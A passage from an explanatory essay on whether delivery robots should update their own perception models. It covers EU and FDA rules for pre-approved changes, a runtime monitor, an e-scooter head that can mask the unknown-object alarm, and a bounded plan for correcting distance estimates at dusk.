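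The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The delivery robot would probably count as machinery in the EU, since it is neither a car nor an aircraft. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, bars machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting outside their defined task and area of movement. If machine learning gives a safety component such behaviour, an independent body has to assess the component.

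### Changes approved in advance

US medical regulation has gone furthest in approving changes before they happen. A company that significantly alters an approved device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

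In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks companies to describe each planned change, set out how they will gather data and retrain, test and release the software, and assess the benefits and risks. The changes have to be specific enough to test, and the device has to keep its intended use. A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that vary between hospitals.

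Medical scanning is only partly comparable to robotics, because a doctor can often question a doubtful scan result before acting on it, while a robot acts on its distance estimate within half a second.

### Should a robot be able to update itself?

The best argument for central validation is that safety evidence, such as an audit of close encounters, applies to only one version of a module. A fleet of 100 robots that update themselves during operation could produce tens of thousands of versions in an hour, too many to audit. After an accident, investigators would have to reconstruct what the robot involved had learned up to that point, and a correction for that robot might not suit the others. Updates during operation have also often made models worse, as in Han and colleagues' forecasting experiments.

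Supporters of central validation can add that delays mostly cost money, because the operator can keep the robots indoors at dusk until the new version is ready.

The opposing argument is that the risk can change even when the module is frozen. Engineers validate a module under certain conditions, and the evidence goes out of date when those conditions change, just as it does when the weights change. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out that training data can't cover all the weather and light a machine will encounter outdoors, and that checks before release are often not enough. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained in summer that has to detect people in winter clothes. They propose a runtime monitor, which can stop the robot but can't train the detector to recognize them.

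Some machines can't withdraw from unfamiliar conditions. A drone that flies into unexpected fog still has to land, and a rover on Mars has no shelter to retreat to. Onboard updates are most justified for these machines, but a bad update is also hardest to undo on them.

Carmakers already accept small changes of this kind. Tesla tells owners in its manuals that the cameras calibrate themselves over the first few dozen kilometres, and that some features stay off until calibration is complete. Calibration adjusts a few numbers, such as a camera's angle. It could compensate for the delivery robot's bent bracket on the same day, without retraining the network.

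Regulators may also be starting to consider the harm that a better system would prevent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's new draft, describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". A system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. The draft would also allow "shadow operations" to gather experience. The credit resembles the argument that later benefits can justify some risk now, but neither proposal would let a model learn in flight.

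In the evidence so far, unrestricted updates have not reliably outperformed a frozen module, so the second position depends on the mechanism that keeps updates within bounds.

### Bounds that hold and bounds that don't

Shoeb and colleagues add to the existing network without changing its weights, because certification may limit such changes. When a new kind of object, such as an e-scooter, becomes common, a user picks it out and the system searches unlabelled recordings for similar examples. It then trains a small extra output, or head, for the new class. The researchers intend this to make updates faster than full retraining.

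Freezing the old weights doesn't fully protect the old classes, because the new head can claim objects that belong to them. Shoeb and colleagues recognise this and train each head to keep its distance from the classes already learned. But the head also affects the alarm for unfamiliar objects, which uses the score

*log( p_out / max(p̂_in, p_in) )*

where *p_out* measures how well the object fits the model of unknown things, *p̂_in* how well it fits familiar things in general, and *p_in* how well it fits the best single class. Suppose a child on a toy scooter has values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 1.1, so the system flags the child as unknown and the car keeps a wider margin. If the new e-scooter head then gives the child a value of 0.9, the score drops to −0.4 and the flag disappears. An error in the new class can therefore remove the extra caution as well.

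The alarm also misses some unfamiliar objects before any update. Shoeb and colleagues tested it on two sets of street recordings with 16 kinds of object that the network had not seen in training. Its F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the unfamiliar objects and raises few false alarms, was 80% on one set and 54% on the other. A competing model with three times as many parameters reached 86% and 57%.

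A useful bound limits what an update can make the robot do, because limiting how many weights can change doesn't reliably limit harm. In the earlier example of 60 shadows and four pedestrians, changing a single number was enough to misclassify all four people as shadows. If engineers can list every behaviour an update could produce and test each one before release, the two positions no longer conflict, because central validation has already covered whatever the robot learns.

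### A plan for the robot at dusk

If the operator wants the robot to correct its own distance estimates and prepares a plan with the FDA's three parts, that plan would also fit the AI Act's exemption for planned changes, where that exemption applies.

The first part describes the change, in which the network stays frozen and the robot multiplies each distance estimate by a number *c*. The planner still orders a stop at a corrected distance of 2.5 m, and the robot needs 1.7 m to stop. If the module overestimates distance by half and *c* = 1, the true distance when the planner orders the stop is only 1.67 m. The operator therefore starts *c* at 0.8, which raises the true distance to 2.08 m and leaves a clearance of about 0.4 m. The robot may lower *c* in steps of 0.05 to a minimum of 0.6, which gives five possible settings, but only the central office may raise it.

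Under the second part, the robot uses close views of bollards and other fixed objects to label its earlier images, and lowers *c* by one step if more than 5 of the last 50 objects were nearer than the corrected estimate. If the robot always overestimated distance by half, *c* would stop at 0.65 after three steps, leaving a clearance of about 0.9 m. If each step needs 50 new objects and the robot passes one a minute, the three steps would take two and a half hours of dusk, compared with seven weeks for the central cycle.

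The third part weighs benefits and risks, and the operator would need evidence for several claims:

- The robot is acceptably safe at *c* = 0.8, before it has learned anything. This takes tests with a dummy and a large audit of close encounters at dusk, and it is by far the most expensive item.
- Lowering *c* never makes the robot brake later or swerve towards someone else. Engineers can replay recorded rounds at all five settings and repeat the difficult cases in a yard.
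- The labels are right. A lidar can check the distances to the bollards, and can show whether the module misjudges people in the same way.
- The software can't leave the permitted range, and it records every change.

If the bollard labels are wrong, the robot may lower *c* for no reason. With *c* at 0.6 and an accurate module, it would stop 4.2 m from everyone. That could leave it stuck on a busy pavement or a tram track, so the plan must also specify where it may stop. If the module misjudges people but not bollards, *c* stays at 0.8 and the robot is no more dangerous than when it set out. Because the correction comes after the frozen network, a monitor can still track the network's own errors.

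The plan does not help with the pedestrian in the dark coat, because the robot has no distance estimate to multiply for a person it hasn't detected. The operator could also permit the robot to lower its detection threshold, since this can only add detections of people. But if the module gives the dark coat a lower probability than ordinary shadows, as in the earlier examples, a threshold low enough to detect the coat would also make the robot stop for those shadows. To tell them apart, the module needs new weights, which require a central release and labelled images of people in dark coats.
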